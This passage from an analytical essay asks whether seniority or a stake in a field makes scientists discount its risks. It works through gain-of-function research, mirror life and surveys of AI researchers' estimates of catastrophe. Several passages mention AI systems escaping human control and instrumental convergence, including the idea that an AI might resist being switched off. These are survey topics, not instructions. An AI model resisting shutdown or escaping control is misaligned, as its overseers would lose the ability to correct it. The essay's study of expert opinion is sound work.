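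So the people closest to the work were the least alarmed, as in the surveys on GM crops and nanomaterials. Edelmann and colleagues suggest that virologists and immunologists know the laboratory precautions and trust them. They also note that the great majority of signatories did no gain-of-function research and had no simple financial interest in it. This is evidence against the crudest version of the incumbency explanation, but a virologist who doesn't work on bird flu may still fear that new rules will be extended to other viruses.

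Nobody on either side was an expert on the whole question. Virologists know about the precautions that protect laboratory workers from infection, and epidemiologists know more about whether one infection would start a pandemic.

The lists are much weaker evidence about seniority. Both included Nobel laureates, so the most eminent scientists were not all on one side. Edelmann and colleagues adjusted for the time since each signatory's highest degree, but did not compare the two groups by age or rank. The petitions are also a poor guide to what most scientists thought. If 150 of 2,000 virologists sign one petition and 20 sign the other, the petitions don't show what the other 1,830 think. Junior researchers who depended on a laboratory head may have had the strongest reasons not to sign.

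The Obama administration suspended funding for some of this work in October 2014, and the NIH lifted the suspension in 2017 after the government introduced a new review process. The debate resumed with Covid-19. In July 2026 the Trump administration announced a much broader policy (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), the policy bars federal money for seven kinds of experiment and covers all pathogens, not only those that might cause a pandemic. About 40 projects the government stopped in 2025 remain on hold, and roughly half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and which doctors can treat.

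Lipsitch had wanted stricter rules for over a decade, but he said the policy could prove both too loose and too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought it was meant to scare people away from all research on infectious disease.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Nobody has made one, and by most estimates it will not be possible for another 10 to 30 years.

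In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria, built from mirror images of the molecules in natural bacteria, might be extremely dangerous (*Confronting risks of mirror life*). Immune systems recognize germs partly by the shape of their molecules, and so do the viruses and microbes that kill ordinary bacteria. If neither recognized a mirror bacterium, it could infect people, animals and plants and spread with little to stop it. A 299-page technical report set out the reasoning. All of the evidence was indirect because no mirror bacterium exists.

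Two of the 38 signatories wrote in Think Global Health that the group included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, and that some of the group had worked for years towards the technology they were warning against. One of these was the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, who had been trying to make a mirror cell but changed direction in 2023, according to Common Dreams. J. Craig Venter, one of the best-known figures in synthetic biology, called for a halt in a statement published in JCVI's *Risks of mirror bacteria*.

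Several of the scientists who warned about mirror life had once been unworried by it. *Biological risk from the mirror world* reports that when *WIRED* asked the geneticist George Church about mirror pathogens in 2010, he at first replied that they could not infect us. Church later signed the warning. Most of the scientists involved were sceptical when they began to look into immune evasion, but changed their minds after studying it. These senior scientists accepted an alarming idea about their own field on argument alone, which is hard to reconcile with Planck's principle.

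However, mirror-life researchers did not raise the alarm for about thirty years, while the field was young and few people had built careers on it. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) recounts that scientists had warned in *Science* in 1992 that mirror organisms would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life. Funders went on treating the organisms as an interesting challenge, and in 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to a project to design, build and "safely deploy" synthetic mirror cells.

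The response to the 2024 warning was quick, partly because there was little work to stop. The signatories believe nobody is now trying to make a mirror bacterium. Several American funders have ruled out paying for it, and scientists at a 2025 conference marking Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. The American policy of 2026 also bars federal money for mirror-life research, although Huxiu reports that no government has passed a law against it. In November 2026 the research organization RAND published *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, 2026) to give officials a common set of facts before they write rules. Its co-author Matthew Nicotra had signed the 2024 warning.

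### Scientists who think the warning excessive

Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, who makes mirror-image DNA, RNA and proteins, made the fullest case against restrictions in *Nature* (Zhu 2025). Zhu agrees that nobody should create dangerous organisms of either handedness, but disagrees about how soon to restrict the research that might lead to them. Zhu's group took nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, and a bacterium needs hundreds or thousands of different working components. Biologists cannot yet assemble even an ordinary self-replicating cell from ready-made parts. Meanwhile, mirror molecules could make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

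Zhu suggests treating the first ordinary cell built from such parts as a checkpoint. Making a mirror version would be much harder, so governments would still have time to act, and they would know more by then.

Others doubt the danger itself. The sugar chains on the surface of bacteria vary more in form than proteins do, so an immune system might still recognize a mirror bacterium. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity specialist at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, supports a moratorium but told Ireland that someone should test this, and that the test shouldn't be hard. Developments Today's *New modeling work does not end the argument over mirror life* describes a study's argument that mirror organisms would struggle to find usable food outside a laboratory. The signatories reply that some microbes live on simple nutrients that have no handedness.

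The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a charity that the signatories helped to set up, asked the US National Academies to hold a workshop in September 2025. The participants did not reach agreement. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records one participant's view that it was too early to identify ways of reducing the risk, and another's that a mirror ribosome, the machine that makes proteins, might be the point at which to stop. A third participant wanted a research programme to reduce disagreement among experts.

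Zhu has a stake, having worked on a mirror ribosome since 2016, and declared competing interests in a *Nature* article. But Zhu knows better than almost anyone how hard the chemistry is, so the stake and the expertise could each explain Zhu's position. The signatories had stakes as well, and some gave up projects. They were also judging a different part of the problem, since difficulty in the laboratory affects when a mirror bacterium might exist, while the harm it would do depends on immunology and ecology.

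The checkpoint is the weak point in Zhu's plan. By the time someone builds an artificial cell, many more laboratories and companies may depend on mirror molecules, and they would resist restrictions that would burden almost no one now. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described the general dilemma that a technology is easy to control early on, but by the time people know whether it needs controlling, too much depends on it.

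### Is it easier to warn early?

Collingridge's dilemma suggests that insiders should warn more readily before a field has incumbents. Suppose two biologists both think a technique has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a serious accident. One has a single student using it, and her laboratory would lose a twentieth of its output in a year's pause. The other's whole laboratory depends on it and would lose the year's entire output. The second biologist has twenty times as much to lose by calling for a pause. As a technique spreads, more of its users are in the second position, so public warnings could become rarer even if nobody's private opinion changes.

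Recombinant DNA and mirror life fit this pattern. The recombinant DNA technique was about a year old in 1974, and only a few people had tried to build a mirror cell by 2024. In both cases the specialists knew one another well enough to organize quickly. Influenza research, by contrast, had established laboratories, long-term grants and a professional community by 2011, and its researchers mostly defended their work.

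But researchers can also organize for purposes other than raising the alarm. The influenza researchers were better organized than Berg's group, and they used their network to coordinate a pause, announce new experiments and defend the field.

Experience could also explain the pattern. When a technique is new, nobody has data on its dangers, so a reasonable scientist might worry. As laboratories gain experience without accidents, the same scientist would worry less, even if they had no more at stake than before. By 2011, virologists had worked with dangerous viruses for decades, whereas researchers splicing genes in 1974 had no such record. Three cases can't separate these explanations, especially since people remember early warnings that worked. If insiders in a young field noticed a danger and kept quiet, historians may know nothing about it.

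Researchers don't always raise the alarm just because their field is at an early stage. In the thirty years before 2023, nobody in mirror biology had much to lose by warning, but apparently nobody in the field had studied the danger closely. Some insiders speak up late. Simon Wain-Hobson of the Pasteur Institute in Paris, a virologist known for early work on HIV, has campaigned against gain-of-function experiments since the bird flu papers. Neither he nor Imperiale, also a virologist, made his name in bird flu, which may have made it easier to speak up. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are clearer exceptions to the tendency to discount new risks. They helped create the methods behind today's artificial intelligence systems and gave their warnings only after those methods had become a huge industry.

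Most of these late critics had secure reputations, as Messeri's account of the early supporters of continental drift would predict. The recombinant DNA case also fits. Pollack was about 30 when he noticed the danger and raised it by telephone. The public appeal came three years later, from people with tenure, laboratories and, in Watson's case, a Nobel Prize.

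## Whether AI researchers' risk judgments vary with experience

Surveys suggest that AI researchers with more years in the field worry slightly less about AI catastrophe, and that eminence makes almost no difference. Several surveys since 2012 have measured how likely people in the field think such a catastrophe is, and a few recorded respondents' seniority. Hinton and Bengio warned about AI after long and celebrated careers, but two people are too few to show what experienced researchers generally think.

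### The first surveys

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled four groups in 2012 and 2013. Respondents assumed that machines would one day match people at most jobs, then divided 100 per cent among five possible outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. These are the average probabilities they gave to the worst one, an existential catastrophe:

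| Group | Replies | Extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| People at conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 24% |
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 18% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 8% |
| Members of the Greek association for AI | 26 of 250 | 6% |

The most eminent researchers were a third as worried as the enthusiasts for general AI, but eminence does not seem to explain the gap, because the Greek members, who were mostly not famous, gave an even lower figure. The main difference was between people who had attended a conference about human-level AI or its theory and people who had not. That looks like a selection effect, since people who expect such machines to matter enormously are more likely to attend.

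In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, polled the Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, all established researchers. Of 193 Fellows, 80 replied. He asked when "superintelligence" would arrive, meaning a machine much smarter than the best human minds in nearly every field. Of those who replied, 67.5 per cent said in more than 25 years and 25 per cent said never. Etzioni published the result in *MIT Technology Review* under a headline saying that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

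Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that Etzioni had asked about timing, not danger. A Fellow who expected superintelligence in 40 years could have thought it had a one-in-five chance of ending in disaster. The poll had no junior group to compare the Fellows with, so it could not show whether seniority made a difference.

### What 2,778 researchers answered

The October 2023 survey of recently published AI researchers by Grace and colleagues is much larger. Respondents again assumed that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and again divided 100 per cent among five outcomes. The median probability for an extremely bad outcome, "e.g. human extinction", was 5 per cent. A minority gave very large figures, which raised the mean to 9 per cent. More than a third of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or above.

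About 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent or more.

Later in the survey, each respondent answered one of three questions about an extinction-level outcome, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the online summary from the organization that ran the survey, lists the results:

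| Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that future AI advances cause such an outcome | 5% | 16.2% |
| Chance that people's inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |
| Chance that AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction, so the probability of extinction from loss of control should not be higher than the probability of extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the median estimate was twice as high. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to one question or the other, so the wording probably caused the difference. The estimates can still show roughly how worried researchers are, but a gap of a few points between senior and junior researchers would be smaller than the effect of the wording.

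### Three measures of seniority

Grace and colleagues compared respondents by number of citations, by when they started a doctorate and by years in their current field. These are rough measures of eminence, age and experience. The table gives the percentage of each group who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent or more. Among all respondents, the figure was 57.8 per cent.

| Measure | Least senior group listed | Middle group | Most senior group |
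|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 100 or more: 62.3% | 1,000 or more: 59.0% | 10,000 or more: 56.3% |
| Start of doctorate | By 2018: 58.8% | By 2013: 58.5% | By 2003: 54.7% |
| Years in current field | 5 or more: 54.4% | 10 or more: 51.4% | 20 or more: 48.0% |

Grace and colleagues concluded that seniority had little effect. That is fair when seniority is measured by citations, since researchers with more than 10,000 were within two points of everyone else. Time in the field made more difference. People with at least twenty years differed from all respondents by nearly ten points.

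The groups overlap, so comparing them understates the gap. Someone with 25 years in the field counts in all three groups in the bottom row and among "all respondents". If half the respondents had at least five years in the field, as the five-year median implies, and 54.4 per cent of that half were above the threshold, then about 61 per cent of the rest must have been (2 × 57.8 − 54.4). The share among respondents with at least 20 years in the field would then be about 13 points lower than among those with less than five.

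However, the figures for the most senior groups may come from very few people. Grace and colleagues looked up citations and doctoral dates for a random sample of 369 respondents, and their charts of forecasts by time in the field and by citations cover 208 and 229 people. They do not give the size of the groups in the seniority table. If 50 people had been in the field for twenty years, the margin of error on their 48 per cent would be about 14 points either way, and the whole gap could be due to chance. With 200 people, the margin would be about 7 points.

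The gap, if real, is modest. Nearly half of the people with twenty years' experience thought an extremely bad outcome at least 5 per cent likely, so the typical answer in that group was a little under 5 per cent. Where people had studied made more difference on the extinction questions, for which the median answer was 10 per cent among people who took their first degree in Asia and 5 per cent among those who took it in Europe or North America.

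The two lowest figures for senior people were 54.7 per cent above the threshold, among those who had started a doctorate by 2003, and 48.0 per cent, among those who had spent twenty years in their current field. Some people in the first group must have entered their current field later, and they may have been more worried than colleagues of the same age who had been there all along, as Kuhn's remark about people who are new to a field would suggest. But the two groups overlap heavily, and a difference of seven points between small groups is weak evidence.

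If older scientists worry less than younger ones, they would not be unusual. Older members of the public were also less worried about nuclear waste. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of American adults, 61 per cent of those under 30 expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, compared with 42 per cent of those aged 65 and over. Harm to creativity is a very different risk from extinction, but if young people are generally more pessimistic about AI, a gap between junior and senior researchers may have nothing to do with what either group learned from research.

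### Newcomers and the typical estimate

If senior researchers held down a field's estimate of a risk, the estimate should rise as new people replace them. AI is a good field to check because it has grown so fast. The 2023 respondents had worked in their area for a median of five years, so at least half were not yet working in it when Grace and an earlier team ran the first version of the survey in 2016. Yet the median estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5 per cent in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

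The median estimate of the chance of disaster did not change, but the median can hide movement because many people answer in round numbers such as 5 and 10. The share who put the chance at 10 per cent or more fell from 48 per cent in 2022 to 38 per cent in 2023. But the share who thought society should give more priority to AI safety research rose from 49 per cent in 2016 to 70 per cent in 2023.

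The survey also has some evidence on whether researchers give the risk too little priority. Grace and colleagues showed respondents an argument by Stuart Russell that a highly capable machine will pursue exactly the goal people give it, even if this has unintended consequences. More than half (54 per cent) thought this a very important problem or among the most important in the field. But only 31 per cent thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, and 30 per cent thought it less valuable. Someone can reasonably think the problem very important but not more valuable to work on today, for instance because they expect it to be easier to study once better systems exist. Someone who accepted the danger in principle but put off doing anything about it would also answer this way. Grace and colleagues did not break these answers down by seniority.

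AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024. In an October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods, it promised the results soon, but they had not appeared on its blog by April 2026. The 2023 figures therefore still seem to be the most detailed ones by career stage.

### Does thinking about it longer change the answer?

Years in a field are a poor guide to how much a researcher has thought about its dangers. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about them a lot, 71 per cent gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10 per cent chance, compared with 34 per cent of those who had thought about them little.

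These numbers can't be right as printed. Of all 2,704 respondents, 38 per cent, or about 1,030, gave at least a 10 per cent chance. The two groups alone would account for about 1,000 of them (0.71 × 1,113 + 0.34 × 621), leaving fewer than 30 among the other 970 respondents. The paper also gives a median of 5 per cent for people who had thought more, which is impossible if 71 per cent of them answered at least 10 per cent.

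The table probably has two numbers swapped. It shows 41 per cent of the people who had thought a lot giving more than a 10 per cent chance to an extremely good outcome. Switching the 41 and the 71 would make the table consistent with the rest of the paper. People who had thought more would then be only slightly more worried (41 per cent against 34) and no less hopeful about the benefits.

On the question about an extinction-level outcome, the median was also higher among people who had thought a lot (9 per cent) than among those who had thought little (5 per cent). Grace and colleagues note that thinking about a subject may improve predictions, but that people may also think about it because it already worries them.

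### Who answers

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who doubts that AI poses an existential threat, suggested after the 2022 survey that junior researchers were more likely to reply than senior ones. Grace and colleagues found the same pattern in the 2023 survey when they compared respondents with people who had ignored the invitation. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69 per cent as likely to take part as the average.

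Well-cited authors were underrepresented among the respondents, but this hardly affects the result because their answers were so similar to everyone else's. If 30 per cent of the people invited had 1,000 citations or more, they would make up about 21 per cent of the respondents. Weighting them back to 30 per cent would raise the share of respondents who saw at least a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome from 57.8 per cent to about 57.9. If 10 per cent of those invited had twenty years in the field and were as reluctant to reply as the well-cited authors, the same correction would lower the share by about 0.3 points.

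Applying the survey's results to all senior researchers assumes that those who replied think like those who didn't, and nobody can check that from the replies. Only 15 per cent responded, so the uncertainty is large in principle. If everyone who didn't reply would have put the chance below 5 per cent, the true share above the threshold would be about 9 per cent (0.15 × 57.8). If they would all have put it higher, the share would be about 94 per cent. Whether to trust the survey therefore depends on how likely it is that worried people replied more often.

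AI Impacts gives several reasons to think that this effect was small. The organizers kept the invitation vague and paid each respondent $50. About 15 per cent of the people who opened the survey left without answering anything, but they could have seen only the first three pages, and the survey first mentioned extinction on the third. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 per cent finished. If the mention of extinction had put sceptics off, more of them should have quit after seeing it.

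Only 10.3 per cent of respondents said that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest, so committed campaigners were at most a small part of the sample. Respondents who had thought about the subject little or very little gave the same median probability of an extinction-level outcome, 5 per cent, as the whole sample. People who had barely considered the question are unlikely to have spent fifteen minutes on a survey to make a point about it.

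Sceptics may still have declined the survey on principle. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who declined to explain why. Only 12 did, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as support for slowing AI down. That is too few answers, from tens of thousands of invitations, to show how common this motive is.

Selection may also have worked in the opposite direction, before the survey invitations went out. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, such surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. People who think AI will come to nothing rarely publish at its leading conferences, and people who think it will kill everyone may not want to work on it. Including more of the first group would have lowered the average risk estimate, and including more of the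 second would have raised it.

People interested enough to attend a public event at Harvard University on existential risk from AI gave much higher estimates than AI researchers did. Before the speakers began, the organizers asked them a slightly altered version of Grace and colleagues' question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean estimate of 50.5 per cent, compared with 16.2 per cent among the researchers, and a median between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with 5 per cent. The event took place more than two years after the researchers were surveyed, when AI was much more capable, so not all of the difference is due to who attended.

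O'Donovan and colleagues collected 4,260 responses from AI researchers in 2024, and only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main worry. This result is compatible with the much greater worry that Grace and colleagues found, because a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent may well worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 86 per cent thought that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario listed. AI Impacts criticizes O'Donovan and colleagues' survey because only 4 per cent of the people invited replied and because its organizers apparently left out a fifth of the completed answers. The published analysis of that survey does not test whether answers varied with seniority.

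Other surveys have mostly found moderate concern, though the figures depend on the question. In a 2019 survey of 524 machine learning researchers, cited by Grace and colleagues, the median chance given to an extremely bad outcome was 2 per cent. In a 2022 survey of 327 computational linguistics researchers, 36 per cent thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. Only one of these surveys, of 216 computer science professors in 2023, was limited to senior people. In it, 72 per cent were optimistic about where AI would end up and 17 per cent were pessimistic. This is roughly in line with Grace and colleagues' own survey, in which 68 per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad.

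### Knowing AI and knowing the arguments about its dangers

Experience in building AI systems may not include any acquaintance with the case for worrying about them. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how well they knew certain ideas and whether they agreed with nine statements about risk, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. The average answers to three of the statements were:

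| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

These groups are smaller than one would expect from the total. The safety researchers' averages are all whole numbers divided by seven (1.57 is 11/7, rounded), and the industry averages are all whole numbers divided by 14. The academics' averages all fit a group of 55. So the safety researchers' averages probably come from seven people, most of them from a fellowship programme in Cambridge where Field was doing the research.

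The gap between safety researchers and the rest is too large to be due to chance, but it is hardly surprising, since people who thought the risks overstated would be unlikely to choose safety research. The difference between academics and industry researchers is more relevant to the incumbency explanation, because a company's employees have more to lose if its products turn out to be dangerous. Industry researchers agreed slightly more, by 0.3 points, that the risks are overstated, but with 14 people in one group and 55 in the other, the margin of error is about 0.7 points. Grace and colleagues surveyed far more people and found the same median in both groups, although people from industry were less likely to respond.

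Field's main finding is that people who knew less about AI safety research were less worried. The abstract says that only 21 per cent of respondents "had heard of" instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. In fact, 21 per cent knew the idea well or fairly well, about 16 per cent knew a little, and 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The share who had at least heard of it is therefore above 37 per cent. Even so, most of the AI experts surveyed knew little or nothing about a basic argument that their own field is dangerous.

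The link between knowledge and worry is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks were overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. Field also reports a contrast that looks stronger. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent thought that people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 per cent of everyone else.

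Part of that contrast comes from the seven safety researchers, whose average of 1.29 on that statement is too low for any of them to have agreed with it. Field's percentages fit a group of about 20 people familiar with scalable oversight, three of whom agreed. If that group included all seven safety researchers, three of the other 13 agreed, which is 23 per cent. With so few people, the gap between 23 and 41 per cent could easily be chance.

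Knowledge might make people less complacent, or worried people might read more about what worries them. To test this, Field gave each respondent one of four texts, including an essay by Russell and, as a control, a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Respondents became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the texts about catastrophe had about the same effect as the control. One short reading is a weak test, but months of argument in the forecasting tournament had hardly changed anyone's views either.

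The worried respondents, in turn, knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, as one would expect from Kahneman and Klein's idea of fractionated expertise. A researcher who has trained models for twenty years may be a beginner at judging whether one would resist being switched off, and a specialist in that question may not know much about training. Field recorded respondents' years of professional experience, with a median of about five among the academics, but did not test whether experience was related to concern.

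### The most eminent researchers

In 2018 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on neural networks. They had worked on the same methods for decades, and LeCun had spent a year as a researcher in Hinton's group. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists their public estimates of the chance that AI leads to catastrophe as 10 to 20 per cent for Hinton, 20 per cent for Bengio and less than 0.01 per cent for LeCun, which is at least a thousand times lower than the other two. These numbers come from interviews and posts in which people meant different things by catastrophe, but differences in definition are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

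Age does not explain why LeCun sees less danger in AI than Hinton and Bengio do. When Hinton and Bengio issued their warnings in the spring of 2023, they were 75 and 59, and LeCun was 62. Training, eminence and technical knowledge do not explain it either. A current stake in the industry fits better, though LeCun's views complicate that explanation. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, while LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta until the end of 2025 and then founded a company. But LeCun has long argued that the large language models on which the industry, including Meta, was spending billions will never reach human-level intelligence. That opinion was awkward for an executive who wanted to protect the business, and it is also a reason to give a low estimate of the danger.

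Company leaders do not fit the incumbency explanation either, at least in the probabilities they give. *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts the estimate of Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, at 10 to 25 per cent and that of Elon Musk, who founded xAI, at 10 to 30 per cent. Both are above the median researcher's 5 per cent, although the median researcher has much less money at stake. A cynic would say that calling a product dangerous advertises its power. If Amodei and Musk mean what they say, any discounting is in how much priority they give the risk, since both companies have kept building more capable systems.

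Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, thinks much of the field is in denial. In the 2014 essay *Of myths and moonshine*, which Field used in the experiment, Russell compared researchers who expected no risk from AI for centuries with Rutherford dismissing atomic energy. The 2019 book *Human Compatible* has a section headed "Denial", about colleagues who argue that human-level AI is impossible, that it is too soon to worry, or that the public should leave the matter to experts.

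The comparison with Rutherford relies on a dismissal that people remember because it was wrong. To show that a sceptic is in denial, Russell would need to show that the sceptic is ignoring evidence, and the leading sceptics do give reasons. LeCun told the BBC in 2023 that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". He argues that the wish to dominate is a human trait that intelligence alone does not produce, and that worrying about how to make human-level AI safe is like asking in 1930 how to make a jet engine safe, before anyone had built one. Mitchell and LeCun argued together against Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark at a public debate in Toronto in June 2023.

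Less famous sceptics gave similar answers when Field asked for the most implausible thing in the reading or the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One wrote that there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another thought the pressing danger was unethical companies, not "evil AI". A third objected to extrapolating from a graph, since a trend can stop. These are arguments about evidence, and the other side can answer them. The jet-engine argument, for example, is strong only if builders will have time to learn from early failures, as engineers did with aircraft.

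The best evidence for Russell's charge comes from Bengio's August 2023 essay about changing his mind. He suggested that AI researchers' self-esteem depends on seeing their work as valuable, which makes it hard for them to accept that it could be disastrous. Someone who had incumbency bias would describe it this way. But people who change their minds often attribute their old opinion to bias and their new one to evidence. Events had also given Bengio and Hinton a reason to reconsider. Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and added: "Obviously, I no longer think that."

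### The warnings of 2026

The most public argument so far began in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a junior researcher aged 27 who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote online that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), this led others at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI to speak out. One leading Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10 per cent (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). Neel Nanda of DeepMind also said at least 10 per cent and called that "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*).

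Better-known figures gave similar warnings within days. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training chatbots on human feedback, as now seeing "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term".

This is the reverse of the recombinant DNA case, where a junior biologist raised the danger privately and eminent scientists made it public three years later. Coxon took the risk that Messeri thought only secure scientists could take, but had already resigned from Anthropic and so could not be fired for it.

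The concern seems to have spread well beyond a few companies. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey from autumn 2026 in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced systems. In 2023, 35 per cent of Grace and colleagues' respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The questions and samples differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a rise after three years of rapid progress would be an ordinary period effect.

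Coxon also wrote that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press" to sound sensible, but express fear in private. If so, senior researchers would seem calmer in interviews than they are. However, Coxon may have heard mostly from people who shared the same fears, and Anthropic's founders started the company because they were worried about AI, so its staff are unlikely to be typical.

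Grace and colleagues' survey is a partial check on whether senior researchers play down their worries in public, because respondents knew that the published results would be anonymous. In these 2023 answers, the most cited researchers were about as worried as their colleagues. Comparing the answers with what similar researchers told journalists that year could show whether they sounded calmer in public.

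## How to tell expertise, cohort and incumbency apart

Even if a much larger survey confirmed that AI researchers with long careers worry less than newcomers, it would not show why. Everyone who was 20 years past the PhD in 2023 finished it in 2003, so a single survey can't separate the effect of experience from that of cohort. Repeating the survey would be of limited help.

### Two models that fit the same scores

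Suppose a 2023 survey measures researchers' concern about a hazard on a 30-point scale, and those who earned their PhDs in 2003, 2013 and 2023 average 10, 15 and 20.

In Model A, the year of training makes no difference. Everyone starts at 20 and loses half a point for each year of experience, while alarming events add 2.5 points to everyone's score between 2023 and 2028. In Model B, experience and events make no difference. Concern depends only on the PhD year, and each year's graduates are half a point more worried than the last. In 2028 the researchers survey the same groups again, along with people who have just finished a PhD:

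| PhD year | Score in 2023 | Model A's prediction for 2028 | Model B's prediction for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 10 | 20 − 12.5 + 2.5 = 10 | 10 |
| 2013 | 15 | 20 − 7.5 + 2.5 = 15 | 15 |
| 2023 | 20 | 20 − 2.5 + 2.5 = 20 | 20 |
| 2028 | – | 20 − 0 + 2.5 = 22.5 | 22.5 |

If events go on adding half a point a year, no later survey will separate the models either. Let t be the survey year and c the PhD year. Model A gives a score of

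20 − 0.5(t − c) + 0.5(t − 2023).

The two terms in t cancel and leave 20 + 0.5(c − 2023), which is Model B.

In Model A, researchers grow calmer with experience and only a stream of bad news keeps them worried, while in Model B nobody changes their mind. If the alarming events stopped in 2028, the group from 2003 would fall to 7.5 by 2033 under Model A and stay at 10 under Model B.

### What breaks the tie

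Sociologists call this the age–period–cohort problem, and usually state it in terms of age and year of birth. *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* (Fosse and Winship, 2019) reviews the many attempts to solve it. Let α, π and γ be the yearly effects of experience, of events and of training date. Adding any number ν to α and γ, and subtracting it from π, leaves every predicted score unchanged. In Model B, (α, π, γ) is (0, 0, 0.5). Setting ν to −0.5 changes this to (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which is Model A. Setting ν to −0.25 gives a third model that fits just as well, with all three effects nonzero.

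Following the same people over time doesn't solve the problem, because it adds only a second equation and there are three unknowns. A single survey measures α − γ, the gap in scores between people a year apart in experience. A study that follows individuals measures α + π, the yearly change in each person's score. In the example, these are −0.5 and zero.

The two equations still rule out many combinations of effects. In the example, experience and events can't both have made people calmer, because their effects have to cancel. Researchers can narrow the range further with modest assumptions. If they assume that neither alarming events nor later training made people less worried (neither π nor γ is negative), the effect of experience must lie between 0 and −0.5 a year. Fosse and Winship describe an analysis of American homicide rates that used this approach. Assuming that the effect of age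 rises through adolescence and falls after young adulthood was enough to give very narrow ranges for the other two effects.

A stronger assumption gives an exact answer, but that answer is reliable only if the assumption is correct. According to Fosse and Winship, the most common approach by far is to leave out one of the three effects, sometimes without saying so. Anyone who reads the 2023 scores as proof that experience makes people less worried has assumed that when they trained doesn't matter.

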